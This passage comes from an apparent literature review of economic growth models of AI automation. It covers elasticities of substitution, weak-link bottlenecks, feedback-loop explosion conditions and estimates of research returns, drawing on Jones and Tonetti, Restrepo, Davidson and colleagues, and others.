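To get the task shares, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". In the example they print, the instructions limit the lists to tasks that existed at the start of the period and still exist, which leaves out new kinds of work.

They then simulate the future in two ways, both with an elasticity of 0.3. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% in 2030 and 9% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. (When Jones and Tonetti write that growth explodes, they mean this kind of acceleration, not a rate above 30%.)

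The second simulation reaches a singularity with an elasticity far below 1 because automation eventually spreads to all tasks, or gets ever closer to doing so. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in both simulations eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. But in the slower simulation the three endings look the same for about 75 years, so we can't tell from present growth data which one an economy is heading for.

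Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. His example is a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still decides which matrix to invert. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose people's capacity to verify results as another weak link. They argue that this capacity limits growth because the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it.

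*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post from July, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. The post gives 13% as the 2040 figure in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but their March version gives just under 10%, so it helps to name the version when citing the paper.

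### Elasticities for single tasks and for the whole economy

An elasticity can describe how easily a machine replaces a person within one task, how easily one task's output replaces another's, or how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Most of the evidence concerns the third.

Jones and Tonetti cite three estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, all below 1. Gechert and colleagues favoured a mean of 0.3 in a 2022 meta-analysis, Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021, and Young found around 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025. In the task model, these are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. Firms respond to expensive labour partly by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. This is the justification for setting the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which nobody in this literature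 measures directly.

Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and people are perfect substitutes within a single task, differing only in how much work each unit does. This assumption probably fits data entry better than child care, where parents may care whether a person or a machine does the work.

Using the economy-wide figure for AGI can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that production needs two tasks in equal measure, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, and that AI can do only the first while people do the second. If AI grows from one unit to 1,000 while labour stays at one unit, output rises to just under 2. An economist studying this economy would correctly estimate an elasticity of 0.5 between AI and people. If AI then becomes able to do the second task too, the economy can divide its AI between both, and output jumps to about 500. The elasticity between tasks is still 0.5, but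 AI and people are now perfect substitutes, so the earlier estimate no longer applies.

A modeller who uses a historical estimate of 0.5 in a model of AGI is therefore assuming that AI will still be unable to do the remaining tasks. This may be reasonable for the next decade, but they should defend it as an assumption about what AI can do.

Income shares give more direct evidence about computing. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argued that whether a singularity is near depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. If it can replace them easily enough, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not sped up, so Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

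In more recent figures from Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that the total income from it shrank relative to the economy, as expected when the elasticity is below 1. However, these figures come from statistics published in 2024 and reflect computers that could do only a limited range of tasks. The share could rise again once that range widens, as in the two-task example.

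A singularity can also occur without the labour share collapsing first. In the computer-industry simulation, capital's share settles at about 37% on one path to infinite income, because better machines push the share down while automation pushes it up.

### Restrepo's model: every bottleneck automated

In bottleneck models, some tasks are usually left to people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead assumes that with enough computing power, AI can do every kind of work, including physical work. This assumption is broader than defining AGI as the ability to do cognitive work. It implies that enough computing power can make up for even the human touch of a therapist.

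Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if keeping its quantity fixed would either cap output or make an extra unit of that work infinitely valuable as output grows. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising indefinitely. Crafts, hospitality and literature may be supplementary.

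His bottlenecks include more than weak links. In a CES function with any finite ε, even one above 1, a fixed quantity of human work becomes more and more valuable as everything else expands. At some point an extra unit is worth more than the computing needed to produce it, so the economy eventually automates all bottlenecks, whatever ε is. Some supplementary work may stay with people because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the computing.

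From then on, people and computing power add up. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + the computing power that would replicate all human work)

where Q is the economy's computing power and A is the output from one unit of it. With A constant, output ends up growing at the same rate as computing power.

This result also determines wages. If replicating a worker takes computing power that could produce $50,000 of output a year, the worker earns $50,000, and still earns that when the economy is a thousand times larger. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replicate them, since otherwise their jobs would be automated. Restrepo shows that total wages still stay at or above their pre-AGI level, because people could always form a separate economy without AGI. The argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If the separate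 economy had to compete with AGI for land or energy, total wages could fall below their pre-AGI level.

Labour's share of income falls to zero as computing power grows, but the fall may start late. Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, and that of a single brain at 10^16 to 10^18. At the low end, eight billion brains have a combined capacity of 8 × 10^25, so computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold, or double about sixteen times, to match them.

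How automation affects individual workers' wages depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit it. If AI can already do a task and only computing power is scarce, wages change smoothly as firms automate each task when it becomes worthwhile. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough, people with the last skill AI lacks earn a premium, which they lose suddenly when AI acquires that skill.

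Restrepo then lets computing power do research. Technology improves at a rate that falls as technology advances, with a parameter β that corresponds to 1−φ. Once AI has taken over all research tasks, long-run output growth is

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power. With the running example's value of 3.1, computing growth of 30% a year gives output growth of about 40%. This is explosive growth at a constant rate, with no singularity, and it continues even if the population shrinks.

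The absence of a singularity follows from one assumption: computing power grows at a fixed exponential rate set outside the model. Restrepo acknowledges that a growth explosion would require an explosion in computing power. Suppose instead that the economy spends a fixed share of output on computing at a constant price. Output is proportional to Q^(1+1/β), so the growth equation for computing power becomes

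dQ/dt = (constant) × Q^(1+1/β)

With β = 3.1, the growth exponent is 1.32 and the model has a singularity. Restrepo's equations therefore allow growth with or without a singularity, depending on whether output funds computing.

### If AI can do everything

In *Taking AGI Literally*, an undated draft essay that cites papers from 2026, Cunningham asks what standard models imply if AI, using robots for physical work, can do every task that any person can do. He adds 100 million human-equivalent AI workers to the American economy and doubles their number every year, which he considers a cautious reading of current trends.

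With a labour share of two thirds, the Cobb-Douglas function multiplies GDP by 2^(2/3) each year if effective labour doubles annually. That is an increase of 59%, not the third he gives. The 59% rate applies only once AI workers greatly outnumber people. With the 180 million workers that Erdil and Besiroglu count, the first doubling of AI workers raises output by 23%. As capital catches up, output comes close to doubling every year.

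Cunningham expects productivity growth to speed up as well. In Jones's research model, long-run productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers, so he infers that raising researcher growth from 5% to 100% a year would multiply productivity growth by 20. The model requires continuous growth rates, which make the factor about 14, and productivity growth would take time to reach the new pace. These corrections leave his main point intact. But his calculation assumes that the number of AI workers doubles every year, and a steady doubling produces very fast exponential growth. For growth to keep accelerating indefinitely, output would have to fund ever faster increases in AI workers.

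Cunningham answers the bottleneck argument by saying that if a human bottleneck remains, AGI has not arrived. He thinks that economists who forecast modest effects are really predicting that AGI is decades away, and he would like to know why they are so confident. Erdil and Besiroglu include production bottlenecks among the nine counterarguments to explosive growth that they consider.

The reply is logically correct, and Jones and Tonetti's own full-automation case agrees with it, but it depends on a definition that includes every task. Human bottlenecks remain if AI does all cognitive work but cannot repair a roof, or if laws require a human signature. Scarce land, energy and minerals can also limit growth after every human task has been automated, as Cunningham accepts. Similar limits matter in the model of automated research by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in Korinek and Suh's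 scenarios, and inside AI laboratories, where researchers may be hard to replace with computing power.

Another objection is that slow adoption would limit growth. Cunningham calculates what happens if actual output closes only 3.5% of its gap to potential output each year, so that half the gap takes twenty years to close. If potential output doubles annually, it is 32 times its starting level after five years, and closing 3.5% of the gap then adds more than the whole original economy. Adoption at a constant percentage rate therefore cannot prevent rapid growth in actual output when potential output grows this fast. Slow adoption could do so only if the percentage closed each year fell as the gap grew, for instance because firms had to rebuild too much at once.

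### Hammond's criticism

Samuel Hammond criticises the growth models themselves in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a response to the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. He expects AI to speed up growth considerably for a time, but finds it hard to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting.

Among other things, Hammond criticizes the models' reliance on the exponent on accumulable inputs. Growth fades if the exponent is slightly below 1, and output becomes infinite if it is slightly above. He distrusts results that depend on such a small difference. He also doubts that a very large number of AI workers would remain productive, and compares them to migrant workers in Qatar, who he thinks are so numerous that each additional one is worth very little to employers.

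The comparison describes an economy that adds workers while other inputs stay fixed. In the running example, doubling AI workers alone raises output by only 52%. But in the models Hammond criticises, the economy builds machines along with the workers, and doubling both doubles output. Hammond's argument would apply if something else that production needs, such as land or energy, could not expand. Cunningham similarly objects that Hammond never directly addresses the increase in effective labour supply.

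Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one firm or city imply increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria can put its profits into making better pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help to make them. In one family of growth models based on this intuition, research effort spreads over a growing number of products. Philip Trammell's *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes this as one of the two main approaches in current theory. It also notes that forecasts of AI's effects have almost always used the other approach, and Hammond is right that this choice should be defended.

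His most distinctive objection concerns demand. He argues that people remain the final consumers, so if owners of capital spent their whole income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. The models do not require owners to do this. With the 20% saving rate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, consumption is 80% of output and grows as fast as output does. It is harder to say whether people would want so much more of what AI can make.

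Hammond notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet people in Washington pay a human barista several times the average Indian wage, because richer customers want a person behind the counter. If customers insist on human service, it stays a human task however capable AI becomes. Cunningham replies that such preferences affect labour's share of income but not the output of everything else, which could still double every year. He adds that for two centuries people have instead switched from local musicians and tailors to recorded music and factory goods.

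Both can be right, because GDP weights each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose that human services and AI-made goods each take half of spending, the elasticity between them is 0.5, and the quantity of human services is fixed. After a hundredfold increase in AI-made goods, they account for 1% of spending. Doubling them again then raises measured GDP by only about half a percent. Factories and data centres could keep doubling their output every year while GDP growth, which these models forecast, fell close to zero.

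## Closing the loop between output and research

In Restrepo's model, a singularity appears only when output pays for the computing that does the research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already worked out the general condition for a Cobb-Douglas economy in which capital helps to produce both goods and ideas:

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

dK/dt = sY, less depreciation

dA/dt = δK^β S^λ A^φ

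The new term is K^β. Capital does a share α of goods tasks and a share β of research tasks, while the population L and the number of researchers S stay fixed. With φ below 1, everything depends on the loop gain:

γ = [σ/(1−α)] × [β/(1−φ)]

In Trammell and Korinek's general condition, γ is the strength of the full loop between output and research. Growth is exponential only if γ = 1, and any higher value leads to a singularity.

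Each bracket is a long-run response. A 1% improvement in ideas eventually raises capital by σ/(1−α)%, and 1% more capital eventually raises the stock of ideas by β/(1−φ)%, so a 1% improvement in ideas leads to a further γ% improvement after one trip round the loop. If γ is 0.5, successive trips add 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, and the total improvement, including the initial 1%, never exceeds 2%. If γ is above 1, each trip adds more than the last.

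### Proving the condition

This reasoning makes the condition plausible, but it does not prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, explains that Philip Trammell found an error in the published proof and supplied a correct one. Jones suspected a cleaner proof existed, so he put the question to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. He posted the answer in January 2026, remarking that he wished he had thought of it in 2017.

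The difficulty is that capital and ideas each appear in their own growth equation as well as in the other's. A change of variables removes this. Define

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

By the chain rule, dk/dt = (1−α)K^(−α) × dK/dt. Leaving depreciation aside for now, dK/dt contains the factor K^α, which cancels K^(−α). The same happens to A^φ in the other equation. What remains is

dk/dt = c1 A^σ

da/dt = c2 K^β

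where c1 and c2 are constants. Writing A and K in terms of a and k gives

dk/dt = c1 a^n, with n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c2 k^m, with m = β/(1−α)

Each variable now drives only the other, and m × n is exactly γ.

ChatGPT's proof goes on to differentiate a second time. A shorter way to the same place is to divide one equation by the other, which gives c1 a^n da = c2 k^m dk. Integrating both sides shows that a^(n+1) ends up proportional to k^(m+1). Substituting for k leaves a single equation:

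da/dt = (constant) × a^η, with η = (γ+m)/(1+m)

This is the growth equation dX/dt = kX^p again, with a in place of X and η in place of p. It has a singularity when η exceeds 1, which happens exactly when γ exceeds 1.

Depreciation subtracts a term proportional to k from the first equation. This can delay the singularity but cannot change the threshold, for a reason Jones's note only sketches. If growth is so slow that capital stays near the level where saving just replaces worn-out machines, then k is proportional to a^n and da/dt is proportional to a^γ, so growth still accelerates when γ is above 1.

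### The running example with automated research

The running example has σ = 1, α = 0.4 and 1−φ = 3.1. If capital takes over all research, β = 1 and

γ = (1/0.6) × (1/3.1) = 0.54

so there is no singularity. Full automation of research still helps a great deal. Output grows roughly as t^3.8 instead of t^1.2, so after a century the economy grows by 3.8% a year rather than 1.2%. But the growth rate falls all the same, to 1.9% after two centuries.

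With capital's share in goods production (α) at 0.4, its share in research (β) would have to exceed 1.86 to push γ above 1, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. Capital's share in goods production must therefore rise too. It has to exceed 0.68 if research is fully automated, or 0.76 if both shares rise together and stay equal.

Once an economy passes the threshold, its growth may accelerate quickly or slowly. The table gives the growth exponent p for output in several versions of the example, and the time to the singularity if growth starts at 3% a year and the economy is already on its long-run accelerating path.

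| Goods tasks done by capital (α) | Research tasks done by capital (β) | Loop gain γ | Long-run path of output | Years to singularity from 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Grows as t^1.2 | None |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.54 | Grows as t^3.8 | None |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.08 | p = 1.017 | 1,990 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.29 | p = 1.04 | 790 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | p = 1.13 | 265 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite | p = 1.20 | 170 |

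In the third row, the economy is past the threshold, but output would have to rise by a factor of about 10^60 before growth reached 30% a year. Research in this example has such steep diminishing returns that even complete automation gives an exponent of only 1.2. Automation could also raise growth immediately, as AI workers did earlier, which would shorten the times in the table proportionally. If growth started at 30%, the time in the last row would be 17 years.

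### Weak loops that accelerate together

In the row where both shares are 0.8, neither loop can sustain growth alone. With technology fixed, new capital is proportional to K^0.8 and growth fades. With capital fixed, ideas accumulate as t^0.32 and growth fades faster. The two loops produce a singularity only when linked, so an analyst who tested capital accumulation and research separately would wrongly rule it out.

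Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, make the same point with population and technology. They assume that labour stays proportional to capital, so that output feeds population growth. In their worked case,

dA/dt = eLA

dL/dt = fLA^0.75

with e and f constant. If L is fixed, technology grows exponentially. If A is fixed, so does population. Together, population follows 1/(T−t) and technology 1/(T−t)^(4/3), where T is the date of the singularity. The result survives even if technology alone would grow more slowly than exponentially. Replacing A by A^0.5 in the first equation means that a fixed population improves technology only as t², and the pair still reaches a singularity.

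Hüsler and Sornette's equations produce a singularity easily because population already grows in proportion to itself. Any positive effect of technology on population, combined with any positive effect of population on technology, is then enough. In the terms used above, the own exponent on labour is exactly 1 and the loop gain is infinite, so even the running example's steep diminishing returns to research would not prevent the singularity. Hüsler and Sornette offer the equations as an illustration, not as a faithful model of an economy. Today, AI workers would have to provide the link from output to labour.

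### Several research sectors

A model with a single stock of ideas doesn't distinguish progress in computer chips from progress in farming. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek separate the fields that matter for AI. The equations below come from their January 2026 draft, which uses "explosive" for super-exponential growth, whatever its level.

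Consider software and chip quality first. Better chips let researchers develop better algorithms, and better algorithms help to design chips. The draft's example is AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system for laying out chips, which has reportedly contributed to every generation of Google's AI processors since 2020. With Z for software and H for chip quality, the simplest version is

dZ/dt = Z^(1−b) H^v

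dH/dt = H^(1−c) Z^w

Here b and c measure how quickly each field runs into diminishing returns, and v and w measure how much each helps the other. If b and c are both positive, neither field accelerates alone, but together they reach a singularity when vw > bc. This is the loop-gain condition again, (v/b) × (w/c) > 1. For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents, which serves as the growth exponent for the whole network.

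They call this a technological feedback loop, because research improves research directly. An economic feedback loop runs through output, which pays for more machines and computing. Automation strengthens both. The economic loop is currently very weak. With capital's exponent in research at about 0.1 and the draft's other figures for the whole economy, its gain is about 0.05.

### The explosion condition

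In the full model, AI labour is the product of computing hardware and software quality. It does a fraction f of the tasks that people used to do in each of four areas: goods production, software research, chip research, and general research that raises productivity elsewhere. The condition for a singularity is

f_goods + r_soft f_soft + r_chip f_chip + r_gen f_gen/0.6 > 1

Each r is the research return in that field, and 0.6 is labour's exponent in goods production (the draft calls it α).

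We can derive the condition by following a 1% increase in AI labour round the economy. In goods production, it raises effective labour by f_goods%, and output rises by the same percentage once capital has caught up. In general research, it raises technology by r_gen f_gen%, and capital multiplies the effect on output by 1/0.6. The economy spends a fixed share of the extra output on chips. Chip research makes each dollar of chips r_chip f_chip% more powerful, and software research gets r_soft f_soft% more work out of each chip. The sum of these effects is the next percentage increase in AI labour. If it is more than 1%, the second round is larger than the first.

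Without the software and chip terms, this condition is γ > 1 rearranged. If AI does all general research and no goods tasks, the sum is r_gen/0.6, which matches the 0.54 in the running example apart from rounding.

For the returns, Davidson and colleagues take 5 for chip research and 0.32 for general research from Bloom and colleagues. For software they use roughly 1, from a range of 0.83 to 1.3 that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated on software such as chess engines and computer vision, not frontier AI. The condition becomes

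f_goods + f_soft + 5f_chip + 0.53f_gen > 1

If AI does the same fraction f of tasks in all four areas, the left side is 7.53f, and f must exceed 13%. The threshold is 20% if AI does tasks only in chip research, about 100% if only in software research, and 50% if only in software research and goods production. The draft also tests a version in which fixed resources, such as land, earn 10% of output. This raises the four-area threshold only from 13% to 14%, because the fixed resources do not affect the chip and software loops.

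This 13% is lower than the 76% in the running example partly because the two figures measure different shares. In the running example, α counts all goods tasks that capital does, including the 40% it does already, while f counts only tasks that AI takes over from people. In terms of f, the running example's threshold is 65% of tasks in both goods production and research. The remaining gap between 13% and 65% comes from the software and chip sectors, which the running example leaves out.

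Chip research matters most, supplying two thirds of the total gain when automation is equal everywhere. If its return were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 28%. According to the draft, the estimate of 5 reflects half a century of extraordinary progress in making transistors smaller, and physical limits may prevent a repeat. The draft therefore presents the condition as a threshold for a temporary take-off.

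*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later VoxEU column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in goods production. The January figures give a ratio of five for that comparison, and ten for chip research compared with general research.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the think tank Forethought, gives rough odds that each of these loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds are higher for all three combined. The software odds are consistent with an estimated return of between 0.83 and 1.3. The chip production odds are harder to reconcile with the model, because the closest counterpart in the model is goods production, where full automation gives a return of exactly 1, enough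 for steady growth but not for acceleration.

### Growth just below the threshold

Automation raises long-run growth well before it reaches 13%, provided that the population is growing. With equal automation everywhere, the equations multiply the long-run growth rate by

(1−f)/(1−7.53f)

Under this formula, growth rises by a factor of 1.4 when AI does 4% of tasks, 2.3 at 8%, 3.6 at 10% and 9 at 12%, so each additional percentage point of automation raises growth by more than the last. In the January draft, growth doubles when AI does 8% of tasks, slightly above the 7% that the formula gives with the rounded returns.

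The formula gives a growth rate of zero in the running example because the population there is fixed. If the population is changing, the formula gives the growth rate that the economy eventually approaches, which may take a long time.

### The 13% threshold and the six-year scenario

The May version of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, NBER Working Paper 35155) has a different headline figure. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The VoxEU column reports both this result and the 13% from January, which may give the impression that one replaced the other.

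The two figures answer different questions. The 13% is the smallest equal share that meets the condition, and it has no date attached. The May scenario distributes automation unevenly and goes beyond the threshold. With the January returns, its gain is

1 + 0.05 × (5 + 0.53 + 1) = 1.33

Fully automating software research brings the sum to about 1 by itself, so almost any automation elsewhere raises it above 1. The scenario's sum is still 1.16 at the low end of the software estimates. It would fall below 1 if the return to software research were below 0.67.

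A gain of 1.33 does not by itself imply a wait as short as six years. In the running example, a gain of 1.29 went with a wait of 790 years, mostly because growth started much more slowly. According to the column, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, a continuous growth rate of about 110%. At that starting rate, the formula t* = 1/((p−1)g0) gives six years for an exponent of 1.15. An economy growing at 3% would need an exponent above 6 for the same wait. Davidson and colleagues write that output could take many decades to become infinite when the feedback is close to the threshold.

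The date also depends on how well researchers work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* starts from the usual software loop, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. With computing power fixed and research fully automated, the growth exponent of this loop is

p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

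The return r alone determines whether p exceeds 1, but λ also affects by how much, and therefore how soon the singularity comes. Suppose that r is 1.3 and software initially improves by 110% a year. The singularity comes after four years if no work is duplicated (λ = 1), and after thirteen if λ is 0.3.

### How bottlenecks change the condition

All of these thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks within each sector, so the effect of AI's share of the work, f, doesn't depend on how much AI labour the economy has. The VoxEU column acknowledges that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti consider central. If the elasticity is below 1, Baumol's cost disease sets in, which the column calls endogenous dampening.

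Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI starts with 13% of tasks in every sector and 13% of labour income. If AI labour then grows tenfold relative to human labour, its share of that income falls to 1.5%. The explosion condition depends on this share, so the gain falls from about 1 to 0.11, and the economy is soon far below the threshold it had crossed.

In May, Davidson and colleagues concluded that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In this example, to keep its income share at 13%, AI would have to do 32% of tasks by the time its labour had grown tenfold, 60% after a hundredfold increase and 83% after a thousandfold increase. So the claim is correct, but passing 13% once is not enough, because automation must then keep pace with the growth of AI labour. The six-year scenario leaves bottlenecks out, as the column notes.

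### Errors in models with feedback

Feedback models can easily count the same improvement twice. A modeller may assume that chip prices keep falling at their historical rate and then add a loop in which AI does chip research. But past research made chips cheaper, so the model counts the same progress in both the trend and the loop. A quick way to find the error is to run the model over past decades, where it would predict roughly twice the actual progress. Double counting also occurs when a model adds AI workers to the labour force and raises capital's share of tasks to represent the same systems.

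Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in their January draft that they count some gains twice. Their estimate of the return to general research comes from data on the whole economy, which already include gains from software and chips. They have no estimate that excludes those gains and assume the overlap is small. The overlap matters little here, since removing general research from the condition altogether raises the threshold only from 13% to 14%.

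The saving rate does not appear in γ, but it does affect the date of the singularity. When capital does 90% of both goods and research tasks in the running example, halving the saving rate nearly doubles the remaining time to the singularity from any given level of technology. More importantly, the condition on γ holds only if saving stays a fixed share of output. If capital instead does 80% of both, and the saving rate falls by 0.1% for every 1% rise in output, saving of 20% falls to only 16% by the time output has grown tenfold, yet γ drops from 1.29 to 0.83 and the singularity disappears.

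A rising saving rate cannot speed up growth for long, because saving cannot exceed output. The same limit applies to spending on AI. The January draft estimates that the cost of building a leading AI model grows about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the cost of a single model would pass 1% of American GDP in 2028. This growth comes mostly from spending a rising share of output on AI, not from the feedback loop. A simulation that extrapolates it should show what happens when the share stops rising.

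The automated share is the assumption that deserves the most attention. The VoxEU column describes it as observable, but measuring it means finding AI's share of the work that people used to do, weighted by its cost, in each research field and in goods production. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines did 81% of business tasks in 2023 can't be used instead, because capital's exponent of 0.4 already reflects that earlier automation. The proportion of tasks on which AI gives some help can't be used either, because needing a person for a task still limits output.

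The January draft treats f as a number to choose and does not model how fast it rises. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) instead derives the automated share from a model in which data make AI better at tasks it already does and extend the range of tasks it can do. Even when the economy eventually automates everything, the human share of tasks falls only as a power of time. With a power of −1, for example, if people did 40% of tasks after ten years, they would do 20% after twenty and 10% after forty. Growth still becomes "explosive" once capital accumulates, so slow automation does not rule out acceleration in every model. But in the bottleneck example above, the human share of tasks would eventually have to fall by about two thirds with every tenfold increase in AI labour. If AI labour grew exponentially, a share that fell as a power of time would fall too slowly.

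## Estimating the returns to research

Automation strengthens a feedback loop only to the extent that research improves technology. Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition therefore depends heavily on the research return r, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Economists can't observe r directly, so they infer it from the growth of research effort and technology, both of which are hard to measure.

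Jones's formula for steady growth links the two. With g_S for the growth rate of research effort in place of population growth, it reads g_A = λg_S/(1−φ), so

r = λ/(1−φ) = g_A/g_S

If research effort grew by 4% a year and technology by 2%, r is 0.5. These figures fit λ = 1 with φ = −1 just as well as λ = 0.5 with φ = 0. Separating λ from φ requires data from periods when growth in research effort sped up or slowed down.

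### From research productivity to r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tracks research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If λ = 1, this equals δA^(φ−1) in the research equation, so it falls by about (1−φ)% for every 1% that technology improves. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology therefore gives 1−φ, and r is its reciprocal.

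The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues find that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in research productivity at 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives 1−φ ≈ 0.2, so r is about 5, the figure Davidson and colleagues use.

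For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s, roughly three times as fast as technology has grown. The running example's 3.1 comes from this ratio, which implies that r = 0.32.

Research productivity has thus fallen faster in chips than in the whole economy, even though the return to chip research is about 16 times as high. A steep fall therefore does not imply a low return. Van Reenen (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a research brief on the same work, suggests that the fall in chips may be steep because research effort has risen so sharply. The conversion to r supports this explanation. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of chip density would slow later progress by 13%, while each doubling of the whole economy's technology would slow it by 88%.

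Agriculture and drug development have also needed more and more research to keep up the same pace of progress, though the returns differ from field to field. These figures call for caution when the extra researchers are AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, so the return to adding researchers alone is lower.

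### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

In Epoch AI's formula for the software loop, with AI doing all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but further improvements are then harder to find, and keeping up the old pace takes 2^(1/r) times as many researchers. If r is 1.2, it takes 1.8 times as many, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.9, it takes 2.2 times as many, and progress slows slightly. If r is 0.3, it takes ten times as many, and progress slows sharply.

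The table uses the VoxEU column's estimate that software efficiency has tripled each year, and assumes that λ = 1. The table's last column applies the explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues to an economy with fully automated software research. It gives the share of tasks in chip research, general research and goods production that AI would also have to do for the whole economy to reach a singularity.

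| r for software | Growth rate of software efficiency after 5 years | Total improvement in 5 years | Automation needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% a year | 3-fold | 11% |
| 0.9 | 68% a year | 73-fold | 1.5% |
| 1.2 | 1,300% a year | 2.7 million-fold | None |

At r = 1.2, software reaches a singularity after five and a half years. At r = 0.9 it never reaches one, but it still improves a great deal, and a little automation elsewhere would push the whole economy over the threshold. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on. After one year, software efficiency would have risen 2.8-fold at r = 0.9 and 3.4-fold at r = 1.2, and current measurements of software progress differ by more than the gap between these figures.

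Chan and colleagues note a weakness in this argument. Some software progress makes AI cheaper to run, which directly multiplies the number of AI researchers. Other progress makes training more efficient, which gives a company better researchers rather than more. Applying the same formula to training assumes that the effective workforce grows in proportion to these gains, which they call potentially questionable.

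### Estimates for AI software

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for several areas of AI research, measuring research effort by the number of different people who have published papers in each area. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how quickly software efficiency doubles in several areas with the growth of research inputs, and concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden) runs simulations over a range of values for r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects most of the published figures.

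| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several | Not given | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, partly because software progress itself is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computing needed to reach a given score in image recognition halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. If research effort grows by 86% a year, about as fast as staff at leading AI companies has grown recently, that interval alone is consistent with any r from 0.4 to 2.4.

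An author count can also be too narrow, leaving out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the area uses, or too broad, including people who contribute nothing to it. Either error distorts the estimate of r if the group wrongly left out or included has grown at a different rate from the rest.

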